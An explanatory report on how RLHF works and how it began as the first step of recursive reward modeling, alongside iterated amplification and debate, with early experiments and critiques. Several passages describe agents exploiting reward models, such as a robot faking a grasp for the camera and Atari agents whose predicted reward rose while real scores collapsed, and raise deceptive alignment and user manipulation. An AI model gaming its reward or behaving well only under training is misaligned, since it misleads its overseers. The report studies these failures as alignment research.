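# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a by-product of the recursive reward modeling agenda

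## How a model is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People pick the best of two or more outputs. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those choices, and the AI system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

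Researchers had tried training systems on human ratings and rankings for years before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. The work was motivated partly by safety, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the first step of a larger plan called recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems trained this way would help people judge the next, more capable ones. Companies widely adopted RLHF, but the later steps of the plan remained largely experimental.

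### Base models continue text

RLHF for chat assistants starts from a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

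This procedure does not specifically train the model to answer questions. On the web, a question may come before an answer, more questions, or the options of a multiple-choice test. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model writes George W. Bush, then continues the sentence with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

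OpenAI's GPT-3 behaved in the same way. When researchers asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four lettered answer options and stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose that example by hand for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and they note that GPT-3 did answer the question about half the time. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as though it were text on a random web page. Users could work around this by putting a few solved examples before their question, which made an answer the most likely continuation, but this took skill and did not always work.

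### Example answers

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and their method became standard for several years. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project. The training set for this step held about 13,000 prompts, some from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model and some from the contractors. The contractors had to write prompts for the first versions because GPT-3's users seldom typed plain instructions.

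The training is still next-token prediction, but on different text. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning is enough to turn a base model into one that answers questions, but it trains the model to imitate what people wrote, which is only sometimes what they would most like to read. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. Imitation also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

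### Comparisons and the reward model

Next, people compare outputs. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt, and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had crowdworkers choose between two replies at each turn of a live conversation when it tested its models against each other. It discarded cases in which a worker was unsure, in both training and testing, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

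The winner of a comparison is only better than the other answers shown, and sometimes, as Lambert notes in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, every answer shown is wrong. Which answer wins also depends heavily on the labelers' instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

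The reward model is usually a language model with a changed ending. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A. The link between these scores and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

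Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

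Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the person chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the probability the reward model gave to the option the person did not choose. Choosing A therefore widens the gap with a push of 0.27, while choosing B narrows it with a push of 0.73.

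Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 100 to every score does not change any prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The comparisons also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, says developers should check a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen, rather than treat its raw score, which the work calls a proxy, as a measure of worth.

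InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices about as well as the data allowed, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the fifth group's 70% of the time.

The formula also simplifies how people behave. Its predicted chance of a person choosing the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real people sometimes misread or click the wrong button even when the better answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% in the example above to about 71%.

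### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

In the last step, the reward model takes the place of the human judge. The fine-tuned model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The InstructGPT team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model. They ran 256,000 rounds of answering and scoring on about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

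A reward model is only an approximation, and a model that trains on its score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The score then rises while real quality falls, a failure that researchers call overoptimization. The usual precaution is to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point:

net reward = r(answer) − β × drift

Drift is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. A drift of 5 means that the answer has become about 148 times as likely as it was at the start, while a drift of 1 means about 2.7 times. The weight β determines how much drift lowers an answer's score. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 2.0 and a drift of 5 scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. An answer with a lower reward of 1.8 but a drift of 1 scores higher, at 1.8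 − 0.1 = 1.7.

The choice of β can reverse the result. InstructGPT used 0.02, which gives the first answer a net score of 1.9 and the second 1.78. Developers have to choose the value by experiment, because too high a β leaves the model close to where it began, while too low a β lets it exploit the reward model. The drift, averaged over the model's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the technical literature calls the deduction for drift a "KL penalty". The software computes this penalty token by token, while the reward model usually scores the answer only once, at the end.

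Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable, and it stops the language model from collapsing onto a single style of answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

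Even with the penalty, InstructGPT at first scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading and translation. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully reversed the drop in scores. Mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning worked better, though some losses remained.

This training takes far less computing than building the base model. The reinforcement learning run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI reasoned in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that so little additional training could teach the model few new abilities, and that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved model's answers and fitting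 a new reward model to them.

### Why comparisons are cheaper

One alternative to human comparisons is to write the reward function by hand. This is easy for a board game, because the rules define a win, but harder for tasks such as giving a helpful answer or scrambling an egg with a robot. In the egg example, which comes from Christiano and colleagues, the function would have to turn raw sensor readings into a measure of success, and a simple formula would probably reward behavior that leaves the egg in a poor state.

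The alternative is to train the model on human demonstrations, which works only for tasks that a person can perform. Someone may be unable to steer a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, yet see at once whether it is walking properly. The difference is smaller for writing, but composing a good explanation still takes longer than seeing which of two is clearer.

Comparisons also have an advantage over numerical scores. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. The reward model, however, saves the most human labor. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to watch all of it would be too expensive. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, at three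 to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model scored the rest.

Human preference data is still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, and much of the feedback that developers use today comes from other AI models. The savings also depend on the judge being able to recognize the better output. People can do this for a short summary, but much less reliably for a long proof or a large program, which recursive reward modeling was meant to address. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people.

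### What counts as RLHF, and what is in dispute

In this report, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then using reinforcement learning against it. Some writers also apply the term to supervised training on highly rated outputs, in which a model writes many answers, people or a reward model rate them, and the model then imitates the best. The argument for the wider usage is that human ratings steer the result there too, and that repeating the process moves the model towards higher-rated answers, but the training step is still imitation. The distinction affects how credit is assigned, because OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the InstructGPT models it deployed used a "slightly different training method" from the ones in its paper.

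People who worry about the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether developing RLHF was a good idea. They disagree about whether the work sped up AI by making language models useful enough to attract users and money sooner, and whether it produced knowledge needed for safety about how to train and judge systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

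## The plan that comparisons were meant to begin

Much of the case for having developed RLHF depends on what its developers expected to build on it, which three papers from 2018 describe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, May) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, October) described iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI system and the system then learns from the team. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, November) proposed recursive reward modeling. Leike was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at the time, while the other two proposals came from OpenAI.

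All three papers came after the 2017 experiment with human comparisons. Calling RLHF a by-product of recursive reward modeling therefore describes what the researchers intended, not the order of publication.

Papers written afterwards are imperfect evidence of intent, because people can find a larger purpose for work they have already done. But Christiano, Leike, Martic, Legg and Amodei, five of the 2017 experiment's six authors, each wrote at least one of the 2018 papers. Christiano also recalls, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), that he first wrote on the subject in 2015, and that in 2017 he hoped to have a prototype of amplification with language models around the end of 2018. The technical details also suggest that the experiment was part of a larger plan, since each of the 2018 papers has a place for a reward model that learns from human judgement.

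All three proposals start from the problem that people can give useful feedback only on work they can judge. For example, nobody can reliably judge a transit system from its design, and waiting ten years to see how well it works gives a very slow training signal. Developers then tend to use something easier to measure. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximize the satisfaction users report might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

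### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues wanted to create agents (AI systems that take a series of actions) that behave as their users intend. One of their two assumptions was that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning systems had already learned fuzzy concepts, such as what makes a picture look like a cat rather than a dog, when they had enough labeled examples.

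The other assumption in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The paper notes exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. It argues that evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This only helps if users can spot an explanation that is persuasive but wrong.

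The procedure starts with ordinary reward modeling, which trains an agent, A(1), on feedback from an unaided user. RLHF with unaided human judges is this first step. A(1) then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, A(2), and in general A(k−1) helps the user evaluate A(k). The user still gives the feedback and a reward model still learns from it, but the user now has help, such as summaries of large amounts of data, background information or solutions to smaller problems. A helper might even interpret the inner workings of the agent being evaluated.

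Suppose a developer wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. A user would have to read every novel in full to judge it, which makes feedback slow and expensive. Leike and colleagues describe helper agents that summarize the plot and the development of the characters, check spelling and grammar, and assess the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than a novel. Most educated people could do these tasks, so they can also judge whether a helper has done them well and train it by ordinary reward modeling.

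Leike gave a more technical example in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), a podcast interview. An agent designs a computer chip that even an expert could not fully understand. The user decides what matters about the chip, such as how many calculations it does per second and how hot it gets, and trains a separate helper to report on each. If the user can't judge the heat report either, they break that evaluation down too, until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training starts with these simplest tasks and works upwards. At the end, a single reward model learns to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and helpers, so that they don't have to examine everything the agent does. RLHF uses the same component, except that here it predicts the judgement of an assisted person.

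The list of things to evaluate has to be complete. If the user leaves out some aspect of the result, the new agent may push it in any direction. For example, if no helper checks durability, an agent that designs chips could earn a high reward for fast, cool chips that fail within a month. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a breakdown of the evaluation and another to point out what the breakdown omits. Leike said in the interview that he expected human experts to write the breakdowns for a long time, for tasks that needed perhaps three or five levels of helpers.

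They also leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each level keeps 95% of the reliability of the level below. Three levels then keep about 86% and five keep about 77%. The actual loss could be greater, since an agent trained against a reward model tends to find the model's mistakes. It could also be smaller if some agents learn to look for mistakes and correct them. If the errors stay within bounds, the argument for safety resembles a proof by induction, in which the first agent is aligned with the user's intentions and each aligned agent helps the user train an aligned successor. Leike told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that his team had not done much work on whether errors accumulate.

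The argument that such a tree could handle very hard tasks borrows from the theory of computation. Finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. In logical notation, the agent looks for an x that makes φ(x) true, where φ is the user's check:

∃x φ(x), "there is an x that passes the check"

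Adding a helper gives a harder kind of problem:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y), "there is an x that passes the check whatever y is"

Leike explained this to a reader in 2018 with an example. Agent A(2) proposes a plan x, agent A(1) proposes the plan's largest weakness y, and the user decides whether the plan passes. A(2) is rewarded if it passes, and A(1) if it fails. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". Leike and colleagues note that finitely many alternations are enough to write basically every formal statement mathematicians care about, which suggests that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

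The analogy is loose because it assumes that the agents find the best plan and the worst weakness, while in real training they find only fairly good plans and fairly serious weaknesses. It also fits critics better than other helpers, since an agent that summarizes a novel's plot is not looking for flaws in the novel.

Leike and colleagues set out research questions that would show whether reward modeling can scale, and wrote that their proposal "should not be understood as a plan" that achieves alignment when carried out. They said the approach's greatest weakness might be that agents exploit errors in their reward models. A year later Leike described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage". Recursive reward modeling was therefore a plan in a weak sense, since its first step had working prototypes but its later steps were a proposal for research.

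### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and handing those to copies of an AI model. The model trains on the person's final answers until it can produce similar answers by itself. Copies of the improved model then help the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

One of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks, in which a program stood in for the person, shows how this works. A machine shuffles a deck of cards the same way every time, and the question is where a card ends up after 32 shuffles. A person can look up what one shuffle does and follow a card through two. The model learns to answer two-shuffle questions by copying the person. To answer a four-shuffle question, the person asks the model where the card is after two shuffles, then asks where a card in that position goes after two more. The model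 learns from these answers as well, and the range doubles each time, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. After five rounds the model can answer the original question directly, although the person never combined more than two steps.

Real questions are harder to split neatly. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person might ask copies of the model how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these judgements as it became more capable, instead of first becoming capable and then receiving a goal.

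The method depends on a person coordinating several copies of the model so that they do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues argue that coordinating copies should be easier than managing a team of people. The copies can work one after another on a task that a team could not divide up and work on at the same time. Developers also train each copy only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences.

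In the paper's experiments, the model learned by imitation, with no reward model. But Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the person and the copies working together, then train the model to maximize it, which is RLHF with an assisted judge.

### Debate

Debate is a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both see the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

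Irving and colleagues illustrate their proposal with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

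Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below a million, which is too many for the judge to count. She also has to say how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points out which. Alice then divides that half and Bob picks again. After 20 rounds they are down to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Since Bob can expose a wrong total this way, Alice's best strategy is to give the right one.

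Irving and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to rank training methods by the difficulty of the problems they can handle, using complexity classes from computer science. They compare learning from human examples to P, the class of problems that the judge can solve directly. They place the 2017 method of learning from human preferences one level higher, at NP, the class of problems whose solutions the judge can check. A debate of suitable length reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. RLHF's low position in this ranking is further evidence that its developers saw it as a beginning.

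The result assumes that both agents play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relaxed the second assumption by designing debates in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. Theorists were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Debate is efficient with your time* appeared.

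These theorems assume ideal judges, so they provide little evidence about people, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debate might also depend on a premise that both agents accept and the judge does not. Debate is poorly suited to conclusions that depend on many weak pieces of evidence together, because it follows only one of them. Irving and colleagues raise all of these worries and admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They answer that the opposing agent earns its reward by exposing deception, but this works only if the two agents remain roughly equal in strength and the judge can follow the explanation.

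Debate also uses a reward model. Irving and colleagues proposed saving the judge's time by training a model to predict the verdicts, as in the 2017 experiment.

### How far the proposals differ

When DeepMind announced recursive reward modeling, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked whether it was simply part of Christiano's agenda. In an earlier post, Christiano had suggested applying reward modeling recursively. Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. His team had thought of amplification as training a model to imitate an expert's reasoning step by step, whereas recursive reward modeling only requires users to evaluate results.

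Christiano answered that he meant amplification as a very general framework with two parts. One part makes a system more capable, usually by having copies of it work on pieces of a task. The other, which he calls distillation, trains a single efficient model to do what the larger system does. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this description, although he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. The 2018 paper also describes the method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of imitation.

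Debate fits the framework less directly, because each agent defends its own answer instead of helping with a piece of the question. But Irving and colleagues discovered debate while trying to understand amplification, and in theory the two methods can solve the same class of problems. Christiano said he and Irving expected either both methods to work or neither.

Proposals that depend on the same ideas offer less hope together than independent ones would. If two methods each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 51%, but it would be only 30% if they succeeded or failed together. DeepMind's announcement partly disappointed Dai because he had hoped for an approach whose prospects did not depend on the same ideas.

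### What has to go right

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared the proposals with several others. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, asks of each one whether its training objective is what people want, whether the trained model will really pursue that objective, whether a leading developer could afford the training without losing its lead, and whether the resulting system could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. Leike separately named two questions on which recursive reward modeling depends: how well a single step works, and how errors accumulate over several. Together they suggest four conditions for the full plan to pay off:

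1. Reward modeling works in a single step, so that an agent trained on direct human feedback does what its user wants.
2. Evaluation stays reliable as tasks get harder, which requires a complete breakdown of each evaluation and errors that do not grow out of control.
3. The trained agents really pursue the objective in the reward model, instead of behaving well in training for some other reason.
4. The method is cheap enough, and its products good enough, that developers use it in place of something less safe.

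The main benefit of a conjunctive plan depends on every part succeeding, so it is less likely than the success of any single part. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four conditions has an independent 70% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Even if single-step reward modeling turned out to work perfectly, raising the first chance to 100%, the total would rise only to about 34%.

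Independence is a strong assumption. If the four conditions were always true or false together, the chance that all of them hold would be 70%. If they tended to exclude one another, that chance could be as low as zero, even though each condition would still be 70% likely on its own.

The effects of RLHF that people dispute, faster AI progress and knowledge useful for safety, do not wait for the rest of the plan. They belong in a separate term:

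expected value = (chance that the whole plan works × value if it does) + standalone effect

If a complete plan is worth 100 units and has a 24% chance of success, the first term is 24. Adding a standalone effect of −10 gives a total of 14, −30 gives −6, and +10 gives 34. The standalone effect is not multiplied by 24%, because it occurs whether or not anyone completes the later steps. The first term counts in favor of the early research only to the extent that this research made the whole plan more likely to succeed.

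The all-or-nothing payoff is also a simplification. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that could scale to superhuman agents, but they said perfect trust was unnecessary and it was enough to show that new systems were more aligned than existing ones. Christiano considers debate and recursive reward modeling plausible for "mildly superhuman systems". Two or three reliable levels of helpers could therefore be valuable even if the tenth level failed, particularly if the resulting systems helped researchers find a better method.

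### Whether the helpers can work together

A more basic objection is that the hard part of the problem is hidden in how the plan's pieces fit together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised this objection to amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He could not see any concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. He wrote that when he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer dealt with some of it but seemed to make other difficulties worse.

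Yudkowsky objects that the conditions conflict. For example, a more capable helper can find subtler flaws in another agent's work, which makes evaluation more reliable, but the helper is also harder for a person to check. Each condition might therefore look achievable separately even though no single design meets them all, and multiplying four chances of 70%, as above, would be far too optimistic.

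Hubinger describes how this could happen in recursive reward modeling. If each model in the tree has preferences about the final output, the models may compete to control it, which would make the system less safe and less useful. Christiano and colleagues had counted the copies' lack of conflicting preferences as an advantage over human teams, but this holds only if training produces copies whose only goal is to answer their own question. Hubinger also finds the result of recursive reward modeling harder to predict than that of imitation. Perfect imitation would produce something like a huge tree of people consulting one another, while the tree in recursive reward modeling also contains models that may have learned harmful goals.

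Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the central idea was well defined. In *ALBA*, named after a version of Christiano's proposal, he considers a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones people can imagine. A more capable agent can create circumstances nobody imagined, where the match may fail. Armstrong therefore thought it made little sense to say that an agent remains "aligned" as its abilities grow, since the word has no clear meaning apart from what the agent can do. He still thought the proposal was good in practice.

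Dai raised a similar problem about people. Human judgement is only known to be safe in a narrow range of situations, and a powerful AI could quickly change the world so much that its user's judgement became unreliable. Leike agreed that this was important, but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user.

Christiano denied that he was simply assuming a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures in training rather than appearing by itself. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat the process. He described this as a goal and had not shown it was possible. He also expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in either the step that combines copies or the step that trains a new model. That is close to Yudkowsky's complaint, but Christiano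 thought dividing the problem in two made it easier to study.

He returned to the objection in 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He conceded that if the whole approach were impractical, this would be a powerful argument against RLHF, largely because most of the benefits he claimed for it would not be real. But he thought this was unproven, since almost all of the arguments describe difficulties that begin after AI reaches human level, and it is not clear how far after. He considered it an open empirical question whether models will become deceptively aligned, meaning that they behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. He thought existing arguments might justify a probability of 50%, but not 90%. He also thought that critics had not ruled out fundamental improvements to RLHF.

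The point about timing defends a smaller plan than the one Leike and colleagues described. It suggests that the method might work long enough to align modestly superhuman systems, which could then help with the remaining problems, but it does not show that people could keep control through an unlimited series of ever more capable agents. The smaller plan can succeed only if those systems do useful safety research before the serious difficulties begin, and Christiano does not estimate when they begin.

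## The first experiments with human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

Every method in the 2018 papers needs a model that can learn from human judgement without taking up too much of people's time. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to and many people who worked on alignment thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems that might follow. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested the idea in four projects between 2017 and 2020, starting with video games and simulated robots and ending with summaries of Reddit posts.

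### Games, robots and a backflip

Christiano first considered an experiment with a program in place of the human judge. Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. Christiano and colleagues used both kinds of feedback on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a hopping robot move to the right.

These tasks come with a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it had learned. They blacked out the score on the screen. They also stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, because a robot whose episode ends when it falls can work out that falling matters.

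Contractors got a description of one or two sentences for each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also mark a tie or click "can't tell". The reward model learned from these choices while the agent was still training, so the contractors kept seeing clips of its latest behavior. To make good use of the contractors' time, the researchers trained several reward models at once and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

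Each robotics task took 700 human comparisons and each Atari game 5,500, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since the computing already cost about as much as the labor.

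In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the agent's interactions, but in a later version they wrote less than 1%. The Atari settings fit the later figure, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.55%.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they were better, apparently because people had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which was a useful hint.

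The Atari results were more mixed. Simulated comparisons brought the agent close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true score. An agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the score, but people rewarded any progress towards passing. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

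Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the DeepMind members of the team, were blunter about the failures in *Learning through human feedback*, writing that in a couple of games, like Qbert and Breakout, the system "failed to work at all". *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the team's joint paper, reports a Breakout score of 20 with simulated comparisons, or 50 with enough of them, and describes this as a substantial improvement. Every result with human feedback comes from a single run, so some of the differences between games may be luck.

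The method was meant for tasks that have no score. The best-known example is the backflip, which the hopping robot learned from about 900 comparisons. The comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. The robot trained with that function did flip, but OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the result as "a lot less elegant". Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from roughly 1,300.

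The researchers gave the feedback for all three of these behaviors themselves, although DeepMind's announcement mentioned the backflip as something a non-expert could teach. The tests with contractors show that untrained people can teach an agent to play a game or move a robot, but there is no such evidence for the new tricks.

In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grip from the camera's angle. The people watching could not judge depth from the video, so they rewarded this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made the distance easier to see.

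The two laboratories presented the work as safety research. In its announcement, OpenAI called it a step towards safe AI because people would no longer have to write goals by hand, and a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behavior. The paper gives the same reason but also describes the result as a step towards practical uses of reinforcement learning. Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results so far held only in very simple environments.

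### What happens when the feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only from the clumsy play of an untrained agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model rated some of them too highly.

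In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games, three of which are very hard to learn by trial and error because rewards are rare. To get past this, they first trained the agent to imitate an expert game tester, using three to nine recorded episodes per game, and then improved it with human comparisons. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

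The combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The researchers called its results in Pong and Enduro superhuman, meaning that the agent outscored the person who had given the demonstrations. That was a low standard in Pong, where the demonstrator lost by eight points on average and never did better than a draw.

To test the reward model, Ibarz and colleagues took one from a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was fully trained from the first step, which should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the actual score collapsed. One reason was that the reward model was imprecise about when a reward was due, which an agent could exploit.

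These reward models had already helped to train one successful agent, and they had worked as long as someone kept correcting them. When an agent found a loophole during normal training, the judge soon saw clips of the new behavior and marked them down, and the reward model learned to score it lower. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only when the feedback had stopped, and concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevented it in Atari games.

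That conclusion depends on a judge who recognizes the loophole. In most of the experiments the judge was a program that could read the true score, so it never mistook an exploit for good play. Real people did clearly worse than the program in three games. They made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons, and they also had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished the agent for dying, although dying doesn't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit on the restart. People's habit of rewarding what looked like progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but in these games it taught agents the wrong behavior.

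### The slow move to language

Christiano wanted to apply the method to language models next, because he thought language was the most important setting for studying RLHF and alignment in general. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype. The transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, was not yet out, so they used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

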